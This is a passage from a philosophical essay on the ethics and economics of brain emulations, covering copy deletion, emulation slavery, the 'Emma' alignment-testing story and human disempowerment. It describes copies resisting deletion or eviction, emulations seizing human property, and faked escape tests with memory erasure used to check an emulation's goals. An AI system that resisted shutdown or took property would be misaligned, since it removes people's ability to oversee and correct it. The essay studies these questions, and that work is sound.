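Even on Parfit's view, more is lost when a copy is deleted the longer that copy has run. An hour-old copy loses an hour, but a copy who has run for ten years has friends and opinions that Ana has never heard of. Hanson expects many emulations to work in teams whose members start together, mostly socialise with each other, and end or retire together. If an employer ends such a team after a decade, nobody is left who remembers the friendships, and it makes little sense to compare that with a forgotten half hour. Hanson isn't sure whether identity between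 copies fades gradually or breaks at some point.

It also matters whether the copy objects. Suppose that at five to ten she decides she would like to go on, because she has an idea for a novel or is just frightened. Parfit's argument implies that she has little to lose, but we don't usually let people overrule a refusal on those grounds. A patient may refuse a harmless injection, and a doctor who gives it anyway does wrong. So an employer who ends a protesting copy seems to wrong her, even if Parfit is right about survival.

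The obvious remedy is to let any copy retire. Hanson notes that retirement is very cheap for an emulation that runs slowly, since cost is proportional to speed. If a full-speed copy of Ana costs $1,000 a year, one running at a thousandth of human speed costs $1. But if Ana makes one copy an hour, twelve hours a day, and they all retire, after a year she will have 4,380 retirees, who together cost more than four times as much as she does. Each would experience about nine hours a year. Slowing them to a millionth of human speed would cut the total to under $5 a year, but each would then experience only about half a minute a year, which is hard to distinguish from being switched off. The right to retire is affordable if few copies use it, so employers would want workers who won't retire.

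### Who can agree on a copy's behalf?

Ana agreed to all this before anyone copied her, and each copy remembers agreeing. But her agreement doesn't seem to give an employer the right to end a copy who now says no, whichever view of identity we take. If the copy is a different person from Ana, then Ana can't sign away the copy's life, any more than a mother can sign away her daughter's. If the copy is the same person, then she did agree, but people can normally withdraw this kind of agreement. Volunteers in medical trials may leave whenever they like, and courts that award damages for a broken employment contract don't usually force anyone back to work.

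Earlier consent still has some weight because it is good evidence of what the copy will want an hour later. If she still agrees then, nobody has overruled her. Hanson adds that emulations who can veto copies of themselves feel more ownership of their existence.

Employers could copy only people whose copies reliably agree to be deleted. This seems fair to the people they pass over, since nobody has a right to be copied a million times. But to learn whether a candidate's copies change their minds in the last five minutes, somebody has to run some, and the ones who change their minds have a claim to be kept running. Even if only one copy in a thousand objects after screening, an industry that makes a million copies a day will have a thousand objectors every day.

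Screening also tells us less about the practice than we might hope. Some people will agree because they have thought about identity and see nothing to fear. Others will agree because they have never thought their own lives mattered much, or because every accountancy job now requires short-term copies and they need the work. The employer has no reason to care which. (Cara, who would accept any wage in order to exist, would make a terrible short-term copy, because she would never agree to stop. So the market would favour people who cling to life in some jobs and people who are indifferent to it in others.)

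### How common would slavery be?

After Caplan's review, Hanson took up the question at length in *The Future of Slavery*, which treats slavery as a bundle of rights over a person's pain, actions and income. At one extreme, an owner holds all of these rights and threatens pain to force people through work they hate, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. At the other, the slave owes a debt but otherwise chooses where to live and work, which isn't so different from having a mortgage. Total control suited simple work, but owners gave more freedom to slaves whose jobs took judgement, because those slaves could do more damage by working badly. Most emulations would have complex jobs, so Hanson thinks debt would serve employers about as well as ownership. The first people scanned would also be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery.

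Hanson also argues that low wages would leave little to gain from slavery. If a copy of Ana earns $1,100 a year on a computer that costs $1,000, a slave owner can take only $100 a year from her, less the cost of guarding her. But Hanson's own estimate allows wages of up to four times the hardware cost, and at that level an owner would keep $3,000 of every $4,000. Slavery would be most profitable at the beginning, before laws had caught up, when the owner of the first scan would have no competitors and would keep $99,000.

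When profits are thin, firms survive by using whichever labour is cheaper, free or enslaved. If one costs even 1% less than the other for the same output, firms that use the more expensive kind will go under. So whether emulations are free would depend a great deal on whether coercion makes them more productive.

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves". He argues that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would decide whom to copy and would choose the docile. Owners of human slaves never knew exactly how much a slave could do, but an owner of emulations could find out by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then demand the same output from the rest under threat of pain. Docile workers wouldn't rebel, so nothing would end the arrangement. In another post from the same month, Caplan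 (2016) predicts that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game.

Caplan doesn't find this future terrible, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. If he is wrong about that but right about how people would treat emulations, this future would be one of the worst things ever to happen. People who share his doubt are the most likely to treat emulations that way.

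Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, points out that the test with a few dozen copies works only if tasks change little. A human owner who checks on the workers once a day would also leave them alone for about three of their years, like sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, adds that nobody thinks torture would make the few hundred most productive people alive more productive.

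The historical evidence is less comforting than Hanson suggests. He puts slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) calls Hanson's review too quick and some of its statements wrong. For example, the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among the roughly twelve million people of the slave states, or about a third.

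Two features of emulation also weaken Hanson's case. One is the control over a worker's reward centres that Alexander describes. The argument that slaves are badly motivated applies to slaves who work out of fear. A worker who gets a burst of joy from every finished task will take initiative without threats or guards.

The other is mind theft. Human slavers had to capture or raise every person they sold, while a thief who copies one file can run as many instances of it as the available hardware allows. Hanson grants that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive worker could fill a whole slave sector. Low wages would not deter thieves with motives other than profit, such as a police state that wants a dissident's secrets or a jealous former husband who wants revenge. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft and consider it an outrage.

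Hanson seems right that most emulations needn't be slaves, but that is little reassurance in a population this large. He estimates that about 0.3% of people are in slavery today, and the same share of a trillion emulations would be three billion.

### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that ordinary caution could lead owners to do serious wrong, even if they are neither cruel nor greedy. They use a story to examine alignment, the effort to make a system's goals fit human ones so that it doesn't become dangerous.

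In one scenario, AI causes a series of disasters in the 2030s and governments ban more advanced models. By 2080 a non-profit called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and attempts to emulate a human. The emulation, Emma, starts as an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans and is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. A million or so years later she can think coherently, and safety testing begins. The engineers repeatedly let her believe that she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and try again. They associate unwanted thoughts with fear until she stops having them. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals stay the same, and give her an aversion to reflecting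 on her own values. For office work, they make her believe at the start that she has just had a nap and a holiday. She goes through about ten million subjective years of this before limited release, and her copies go through about ten billion more before general sale, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in the story. They also consider ways to avoid them, and think each falls short.

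| Wrong | What OpenMind does | Why an easy remedy falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Pleasure later on doesn't undo the wrong |
| Destruction | Deletes many early versions | Backups create more Emmas, and somebody must keep them all |
| Suffering | Uses fear and grief in training | Her early brain states may be too strange for anyone to recognise pain in them |
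| Deception | Fakes her escapes and surroundings | An honest test wouldn't show what she does when unwatched |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs it dislikes | Nobody can build in the right values from the start |
| Surveillance | Reads her thoughts constantly | Any consent would rest on earlier manipulation |
| Exploitation | Sells her labour | Pay isn't fair if she can't look for other work |
| Confinement | Keeps her in a secure laboratory | A comfortable prison is still a prison |
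| Stunting | Limits her abilities | Lifting the limits later may be unsafe |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or contracts | A welfare officer at the firm can't represent her everywhere else |

OpenMind would also have to show that it hadn't missed anything, including harms that no human could undergo or imagine.

The natural defence of the testing is that Emma's life is good overall and that she wouldn't exist without it. Bradley and Saad borrow a reply from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If you punch a colleague in the nose, you can't justify it by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise, even if the rise helped her more than the punch hurt her. Benefits to one individual also can't compensate another, so a happy Emma on the market does nothing for the versions that OpenMind deleted. Bradley and Saad doubt firms would pay for such compensation anyway, since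 many shoppers prefer cheaper meat to meat from animals that had decent lives.

OpenMind might say instead that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each uses as an excuse. Doubt about consciousness doesn't excuse OpenMind either. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1%, ten billion years of testing Emma carries the same expected moral weight as a hundred million years of testing someone whose interests certainly matter that much.

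They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that we should delay them until someone solves these problems. They don't recommend building unaligned systems instead, and they don't think ethical alignment is impossible. Besides a moratorium, they tentatively suggest bans on particular designs, research funding, legal protection, and a tax that rises with the evidence that a system matters morally and with how badly its owner treats it.

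I think the case for delay is weaker for Hanson's emulations, if they are faithful copies of trustworthy people, than for composites like Emma. Emma isn't an emulation of anyone in particular, so she needs millions of years of repair, and no original could have agreed to anything for her. A scan of Ana would already have forty years of upbringing and a reputation among people who know her, so much of the suffering and brainwashing would be unnecessary.

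People would still need to watch and test Ana, because a million fast copies of her could do far more harm than one accountant. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. Their agreement could be real consent, since people who volunteer for psychology experiments often accept some deception, but those volunteers are free to leave. OpenMind eventually tells Emma what she is, yet it regularly erases her memory and stops her when she tries to escape.

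### Servants who want to serve

OpenMind might try to avoid these wrongs by making Emma want the life she gets. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers the most favourable version of this idea. His imagined servants are about as intelligent as humans and enjoy serving. They could leave at any time, never have to do anything immoral, and have wanted to serve from the first moment of their existence, so nobody has overwritten their earlier desires. Bales still thinks creating them would be wrong, other things being equal.

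Bales's reason is autonomy, which he understands broadly as governing oneself. All of a willing servant's desires derive from another person's. It cooks, for example, because somebody else wants dinner. Bales compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Most of us think she lacks self-respect, even though she has some wishes of her own and the servant has none.

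The origin of a desire matters too. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is an easy-going one. The dean then hypnotises Beth into a psychological twin of Ann. The two now think alike, but only Beth has lost some of her autonomy. Bales argues that people who design a mind around their own wishes show a lack of respect similar to the dean's, because they treat an agent as a tool.

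The best reply comes from Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, who imagines a machine that makes people to order. Suppose that in the distant future natural selection produces humans who like nothing better than making others happy. Nobody would call them unfree, or say that their parents had wronged them. But the machine could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them today, and if the natural person is free, it is hard to see why the duplicate wouldn't be. We all start life with desires we didn't choose, such as hunger, but we can resist them, as Gandhi did when he fasted. A servant who loved folding laundry could likewise reflect on that love and resist it. Petersen also uses the example of a Labrador to answer the objection that a designed desire isn't really one's own. People bred Labradors to fetch, yet a Labrador's desire to fetch a stick seems to be its own.

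Bales answers that Labradors have plenty of other interests and often want to fetch long after their owners have had enough. He also argues that a servant can still have a complaint even if it would otherwise never have existed. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is worth living.

Petersen's duplicate is a good argument that there needn't be anything wrong with the servant. It is a weaker argument that the servant's makers did nothing wrong, since Kavka's child could also be an exact duplicate of a child whose parents wanted it for its own sake. If the objection is to making willing servants, it doesn't follow that we should stop them from serving once they exist, though we would owe them a real chance to change their minds.

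An ordinary emulation isn't a willing servant in Bales's sense, because it has the full range of human desires. An employer could bring it closer to being one by weakening its other interests. Searching a billion people for someone to emulate who cares only about pleasing her boss isn't much better.

Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe that joyfully dives into the sun to collect data. They argue that creating it would be wrong if the mission were trivial enough, because the probe would value itself too little. The same objection applies to Ana's short-term copy if Parfit is wrong, because she would be willingly dying to get a tax return done, whereas on his view she gives up only an hour's memories.

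### Emulated animals

Engineers would practise first on animals, which can't consent to being copied, altered or deleted. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a principle of assuming the most, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Experimenters would have to justify hurting a virtual mouse and relieve its pain where they could, as they would with a laboratory mouse. Sandberg argued that it is better to treat a mere imitation as the real thing than to mistreat a being that can suffer.

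Emulation would make some of this easier. Researchers could completely block the output of an emulated mouse's pain system without a drug's side effects. But this works only if they know every process that produces suffering. A half-finished emulation might feel a kind of distress that no healthy mouse feels, much as Emma spends about a million years in something like psychosis.

The principle would require little for today's fly simulations, since few laboratories have to justify how they treat real flies. It would make a large difference for emulated mice, and existing rules would need some changes. Ethics committees often limit the number of animals in an experiment, but a laboratory with one emulated mouse could repeat a painful test a million times overnight, so a committee would have to limit runs as well. Not all researchers are used to thinking this way. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024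 study that simulated brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that, unlike experiments on human subjects, virtual interventions have no limits.

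## What would biological humans gain and lose?

A copy of Ana will do a year's accounts for about $1,100, which pays for her computer and leaves a little over. A human accountant who wanted the job would have to accept the same pay, which wouldn't cover her food. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that all humans would quickly have to retire. Emulations are so similar to humans that if they do any job much better, they probably do nearly every job better.

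Economists often answer worries about automation with the idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing would take time away from her legal work. But this works only because the lawyer's hours are limited. If she can run another copy of herself for $1,000 a year, the secretary has to cost less than that. He might still find work at some wage, but not one he could live on. Horses had the same problem when cars arrived. Hanson writes in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that most of them "could not afford subsistence wages". A few people would keep their jobs because customers wanted a human priest or a hand-thrown pot, but everyone else would need another source of income.

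### Growing rich on savings

Hanson points out in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* that humans would begin the era owning all the capital. If the economy doubles every month and a person's savings grow with it, the savings double 24 times in two years. They grow by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, so $1,000 becomes about $17 billion. This result depends heavily on the savings keeping pace with the economy.

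| Time for savings to double | Growth in two years | $1,000 becomes | Owner's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 million-fold | $17 billion | Unchanged |
| 2 months | 4,096-fold | $4.1 million | 1/4,096 of what it was |
| 6 months | 16-fold | $16,000 | About a millionth of what it was |
| 15 years (like today's economy) | 1.1-fold | $1,100 | About a 15-millionth of what it was |

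Even the first row assumes that the person owns something at the start and that nobody takes it away. Many people have no savings or owe more than they own, so they have no net wealth that could grow 17-million-fold.

What people own also matters. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, points out that English aristocrats before the industrial revolution owned all the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Somebody whose only asset is a small house might miss out in the same way, especially if the companies that build emulation hardware don't sell shares to the public.

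Bostrom thinks most humans might end up poor. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he imagines them as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings" or on state subsidies, in a world with anti-ageing medicine and virtual realities that they generally can't afford. Katja Grace, who ran the discussion, thought this unlikely. She expected humans to do quite well if they had some capital, didn't lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and didn't multiply too fast. These risks didn't seem very large to her.

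The condition about population will almost certainly hold over two years, because humans can't have children fast enough to break it. It is less likely to hold over centuries, and Bostrom describes a world in which population has already caught up with wealth. Caplan argues in *Good News About Subsistence* that a family can keep its descendants out of poverty in the long run by having few children and leaving them land and shares in a trust, though other families will increasingly outnumber them.

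Hanson and Caplan disagree about most of this subject but nearly agree about human incomes. In a post for Econlib (2011), Caplan reported a conversation in which they concluded that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but humans would stay well off because they owned land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations tend to become richer. The blogger Matt Yglesias took this vision as a powerful argument for socialism. Caplan replied in a second Econlib post that even token assets would make someone rich, and that the better-off would need to be only slightly generous to look after people who owned nothing.

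People without savings would need help as soon as their wages fell, when the donors' fortunes had only begun to grow. Giving would be easier by the end, when a person with $17 billion could give someone $17,000 with a millionth of it.

Readers of both posts objected that land would become very expensive. Suppose a retired couple have $1 million, which doubles every two months, and pay $1,000 a month in rent, which doubles every month along with the economy. After seventeen months they have $46 million left, and the next month's rent is $131 million. A couple who owned their home would avoid this problem. Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while", which would keep rural rents down. But if the economy kept using as much energy per dollar as it does now, after about thirteen monthly doublings it would need more power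 than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Emulations would have to become vastly more efficient, as Hanson thinks they could, or they would soon want rural land too.

The era would last two years, a small part of a human life. A woman who was 40 when it began would be 42 when it ended, with perhaps half her life still to come, and Hanson says he has no idea what would follow. Her billions would keep their value only if whoever ran the next era still recognised her claim to them.

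### Would emulations leave human property alone?

Hanson hopes that humans would become like today's retirees. Workers don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because they have pensioners in their families and partly because workers rely on the same courts and banks. Emulations would have similar reasons for restraint, since they would retire too, after perhaps a subjective century of work.

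An example from Alexander's *Book Review* shows how similar retired humans and retired emulations might be. If running at full speed costs $100 a year, an emulation with only $10 in savings can retire to a thousandth of that speed and pay its ten cents a year from a bond that yields 1%. Like a retired human, this emulation is slow, does no useful work and lives entirely on a financial claim. If working emulations cancelled the bonds of owners like these, they would lose their own pensions too.

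But they could cancel just the bonds that humans held and honor the rest. Nazi Germany seized the homes and businesses of Jews while its courts went on enforcing contracts between other Germans. Hanson knows that shared interests don't protect a group that everyone can easily single out. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where what matters most is whether the locals respect your property. He thinks humans would be safest if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with us. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that the two groups should live among each other, so that many alliances include members of both.

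The rest of his forecast makes that difficult. Humans would live outside the emulations' cities, and a typical emulation would think a thousand times faster than they do. A five-minute phone call with a human cousin would last about three and a half days for the emulation. If emulations spent one of their years on a lawsuit over a human's house, the case would last about nine hours for the owner. The first emulations would remember human families and friends, but those ties would be hard to keep up.

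Many emulations would also have no pension to protect. MinibearRex (2012) summarises Carl Shulman's 2008 objection that slightly better emulations would keep replacing older ones. Those who couldn't pay for their hardware would face "eviction", which they would have strong reason to resist. The owners of that hardware might well be human. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), that AI systems would be less likely to attack people if they could own property, make contracts and sue. But an emulation that spends its whole wage on renting hardware gets little from the right to own property, and if it is about to lose that hardware, it may not care whether the banks survive.

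In an exchange with Hanson, Caplan also objected that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He estimated that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be around 40%. That requires about a hundred generations. At Hanson's typical speed, a thousand times that of humans, and with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty generations in a year. The chance would then be 18% in one year and 33% in two.

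The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. If the first emulations leave humans alone because theft would damage their own banks, the next ones will probably have the same reason. The danger would be greatest when that reason stopped applying, for example if humans started using separate banks. Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". That seems a fair description of his argument, though a reasonable hope is a weak basis for the safety of eight billion people.

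### Rich but powerless

Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. Caplan doubts that humans should mind giving up the work, since nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves. He thinks humans would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that biological humans would stay in charge. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. People have some deliberate control as voters and shoppers, but governments also need them as taxpayers and as soldiers, who might refuse orders. Governments therefore have reasons to educate people and keep them fairly content, even where nobody votes. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to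 be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put every government in that position.

They distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because machines outbid them, from relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence. Compound growth makes relative disempowerment easy to reach. If the economy doubles every month and humans spend a tenth of their returns, after two years they will be about three million times richer, but their share of the world's wealth will have fallen by four-fifths.

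Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines to pay everyone a pension would move the problem to the state. People would then get their whole income from a government that no longer depended on them for anything.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans would keep most of the money. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If competition drives AI wages down to subsistence, most income will still come from capital, and if wages stay higher, governments can tax them at more than 50%. It considers it more likely that a few humans end up with nearly all the power. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to reach an agreement with each other.

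In the emulation economy too, much of the money would go to the owners of capital. Of the $1,100 that a copy of Ana earns, $1,000 goes to whoever owns her computer. But the owners would depend on courts and police to enforce their claims, and emulations would probably staff both. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* can assume that well-designed AI systems will do what their owners want, but emulations would be people with their own interests. The argument that human owners would stay rich therefore depends on Hanson's argument about property.

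The same fact makes other parts of the warning less worrying. Kulveit and colleagues fear institutions that no longer depend on human minds, but institutions run by emulations still would. An emulated police officer ordered to evict a village of humans could refuse for the same reasons a human officer might. The culture would probably still have jokes, songs and religions that we could recognise, though it might change too fast for us to follow. Biological humans would lose control of institutions to other people, somewhat as the English aristocracy did, and how much they suffered would depend on how those people treated them.

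*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. That objection matters for whether such a future will arrive, but not for how humans would fare beside trillions of emulations if progress did continue that far.

### Could humans join them?

A human who was tired of living on the margins might want to become an emulation. Few would find work that way. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would descend from a few hundred people, and that he was already too old to found a successful copy family, though he would love to see their world. But a human with capital wouldn't need a job. She could rent a computer for $1,000 a year and live as a retired emulation at ordinary human speed. (She would need to check the law first. If a court treated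 her scan as a death, her savings would go to her heirs.)

The first scans would destroy the brain, so she would also have to decide whether she would survive. Ana continues when her short-term copy ends, but after this scan only the copy would remain. On Parfit's view this needn't be much of a loss, since the person's memories, intentions and character would all continue. But if a person is a particular living brain, she would die in the scan, and the copy would be someone else with her memories.

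Biostasis means preserving people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 biostasis practitioners to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves, or of someone they knew who had signed up for preservation.

| Would it be genuine revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
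|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards yes | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards no | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 (18%) |

So 73% at least leaned towards survival and 23% leaned against it. But only 22 of the 46 people invited replied, and people who choose this field are presumably more hopeful about revival than most. In a survey of cryonicists, who hope to be revived after being frozen, about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Philosophers are more doubtful still. When Bourget and Chalmers asked them about a similar puzzle, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, 40% called it death and 35% called it survival.

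Asking the first emulations whether people survive the procedure wouldn't help. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about the procedure would, by definition, be enthusiastic too. It would remember lying down for the scan and sincerely report that it had survived, whether or not it had.

A woman with a week to live might reasonably accept a scan that destroys her brain, because she would lose only a week if she didn't survive as the emulation. A healthy 30-year-old could lose fifty years, and would do better to wait for a scanner that leaves the brain intact. Even if she did survive as an emulation, she would be running on a computer that someone else controls. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, with decades of life left. Those who agree will mostly be people who already believe they would survive, so the emulations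 descended from them will probably believe it too.

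## How should an emulation's life be weighed against a human's?

Hanson's economy might hold a trillion emulations alongside eight billion biological humans. If an emulation's life matters as much as a human's, nearly everything good or bad in that world happens to emulations. But if emulations are not conscious, so that there is nothing it is like to be one, even those that seem contented may matter no more morally than calculators. If they are conscious, we still have to decide what to count, because an emulation can run a thousand times faster than a human and can exist in a thousand identical copies.

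### Would emulations be conscious?

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides theories of consciousness into two camps. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience. But nobody knows how neurons do it either, so he doesn't think our ignorance counts against silicon in particular.

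In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain bit by bit. Suppose surgeons swap one of Ana's neurons for a tiny device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then swap another, until none of the original cells remain. Ana's behaviour never changes. If her consciousness vanished all at once, it would have depended on a single neuron, or on a piece of one if the surgeons worked in smaller steps. If it faded gradually, then halfway through Ana would see only dim greys while sincerely describing a brilliant red. She would be badly wrong about her own experience despite being rational and paying attention. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness would survive intact. Her new brain has the same organisation as an emulation, so an emulation should be conscious too.

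The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) collects several replies in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If consciousness does depend on living cells, Ana's experience would change as they disappeared, though she might not notice. Others doubt that anyone could build the devices. Rosa Cao points out that neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Some of the signals neurons send also seem to protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which makes it hard to separate what a neuron computes from how it stays alive. Seth himself thinks consciousness depends on our being living organisms. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth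 appeals to might not be unique to living things.

Working emulations would answer some of these doubts. If a program could do Ana's job, recognise her friends and tell her jokes, engineers would evidently have reproduced whatever nitric oxide and the rest contribute to her behaviour. Block's objection would remain, because it allows the behaviour to continue without the experience. Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, whereas a simulated computer really is a computer. Even if an emulation behaved perfectly, we couldn't tell from its behaviour whether simulating consciousness is like simulating a rainstorm or like simulating a computer.

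A different objection comes from integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts influence one another as a single whole. An ordinary computer runs an emulation as a long series of small steps, so its physical wiring can look nothing like a brain's even when the program resembles one. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues therefore write in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that such a simulation won't have the same cause-effect structure as the brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives a small worked example in which a computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different structure.

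If the theory is right, whether an emulation is conscious could depend on its hardware. One copy of Ana might run on an ordinary server and another on a chip with physical connections like a brain's. Both would praise the coffee, but perhaps only the copy on the chip would taste it. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on the gradual-replacement story to criticise this result, and finds tensions in how the theory treats self-knowledge. The copy on the server would be as sure of her own consciousness as the original Ana is, so if she is wrong, it is hard to see what justifies the original's confidence.

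Functionalism still seems to have the stronger argument, but there is plenty of room for doubt. Asking an emulation won't remove that doubt, just as it wouldn't show whether people survive the scan.

### Caplan's three questions

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three scenarios on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: the Earth as it is, the emulation era as Hanson describes it, and the same era if it ended in human extinction within one calendar year. Hanson protested that he had written as an expert on facts, so his values shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of his book. He then answered, taking the scale to cover the value of the entire future, from the worst case to the best.

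| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they go extinct naturally | 2 |
| The world reaches the emulation era, with a decent chance of going further | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan reported the answers in another Econlib post and wrote that he had expected and feared them. He said that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that "an infinite population of ems would not mitigate this unparalleled disaster". Hanson replied that a drop from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. He also accused Caplan of caring only about creatures made from atoms with a particular number of protons.

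On Hanson's scale, the loss of biological humanity is one thirtieth as large as the gain from reaching the emulation era. That is roughly what one would expect from someone confident that emulations are conscious, since nearly everyone alive at the time would be an emulation and would survive. Caplan isn't confident of this at all, and in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* he asks why mere simulations would be conscious. If they aren't, the third future contains no human experience after the first year, and its score of 4.9 is far too high.

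But consciousness isn't the only point of disagreement. Human extinction within a year would kill eight billion people, which would be a catastrophe for them however well the emulations were doing. A reader named Jared suggested a case that separates the worry about these deaths from the worry about biological humanity ending. Everyone wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged, with cheap robot bodies available. Biological humanity has ended, but if people survive the transfer, nobody has died. Someone who could accept that outcome but not Hanson's third future objects to the deaths and has no special attachment to biology.

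Caplan's "infinite" is harder to defend. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that emulations are conscious should think that enough happy ones would make up for part of the loss, unless they believe, as people with a person-affecting view do, that creating happy people is no gain in itself.

### Does it matter that a mind has a backup?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), tries to avoid the question of consciousness. He starts from a horror of destroying irreplaceable things, such as a person, an endangered species or the Library of Alexandria. Deleting the last copy of an emulation would then be murder, because it would deprive everyone else of a unique store of knowledge and experience. Deleting one of several identical copies would be more like damaging property, since somebody could restore it from backup.

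Aaronson thinks it may be impossible to back up a biological human. Quantum physics forbids perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, and he conjectures that our choices might depend on such states. If they do, humans and emulations could differ in moral status because only emulations could be backed up, which is a practical reason rather than a prejudice in favour of biology.

Aaronson's principle explains fairly well why losing an hour-old copy of Ana seems less serious than losing one who has lived apart for ten years. But the principle covers only destruction. Suppose someone tortures a copy for an hour and then restores her from a backup made that morning. Very little knowledge is lost, yet the torture would be terrible if she can suffer, so we also need to consider whether she is conscious.

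The principle also makes your protection depend on whether someone else has stored a copy of you. If Aaronson is wrong about the physics and a hospital has a perfect scan of you, most people would still say that killing you was murder.

### Counting a life at a fraction of its value

If we can't find out whether emulations are conscious, we might multiply their interests by the probability that they are, as Bradley and Saad do with Emma's. At a probability of 20%, a trillion emulations would weigh as much as 200 billion humans, 25 times the biological population. They would weigh less than the biological humans only if the probability were below 0.8%.

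Weighting an emulation's interests by the probability that it is conscious works well enough for small decisions. If a dollar would spare an emulation what may be an hour of agony, a 20% chance that it is conscious is reason enough to spend the dollar. The method works less well for decisions about the whole future, because the doubts about different emulations aren't independent. A trillion emulations on the same kind of hardware are probably all conscious or all unconscious. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a trillion emulations replace eight billion humans, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the emulations are conscious. The expected number of conscious lives is 900 billion, but there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever experience anything again. We can't tell from the expected total whether that risk is reasonable.

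Multiplying the probability of consciousness by the number of copies also gives a lot of influence to whoever can make the most copies. Suppose a firm has a program that we think has a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious. If the firm makes a quadrillion copies, they will have the weight of a billion people, and the firm can claim to speak for them.

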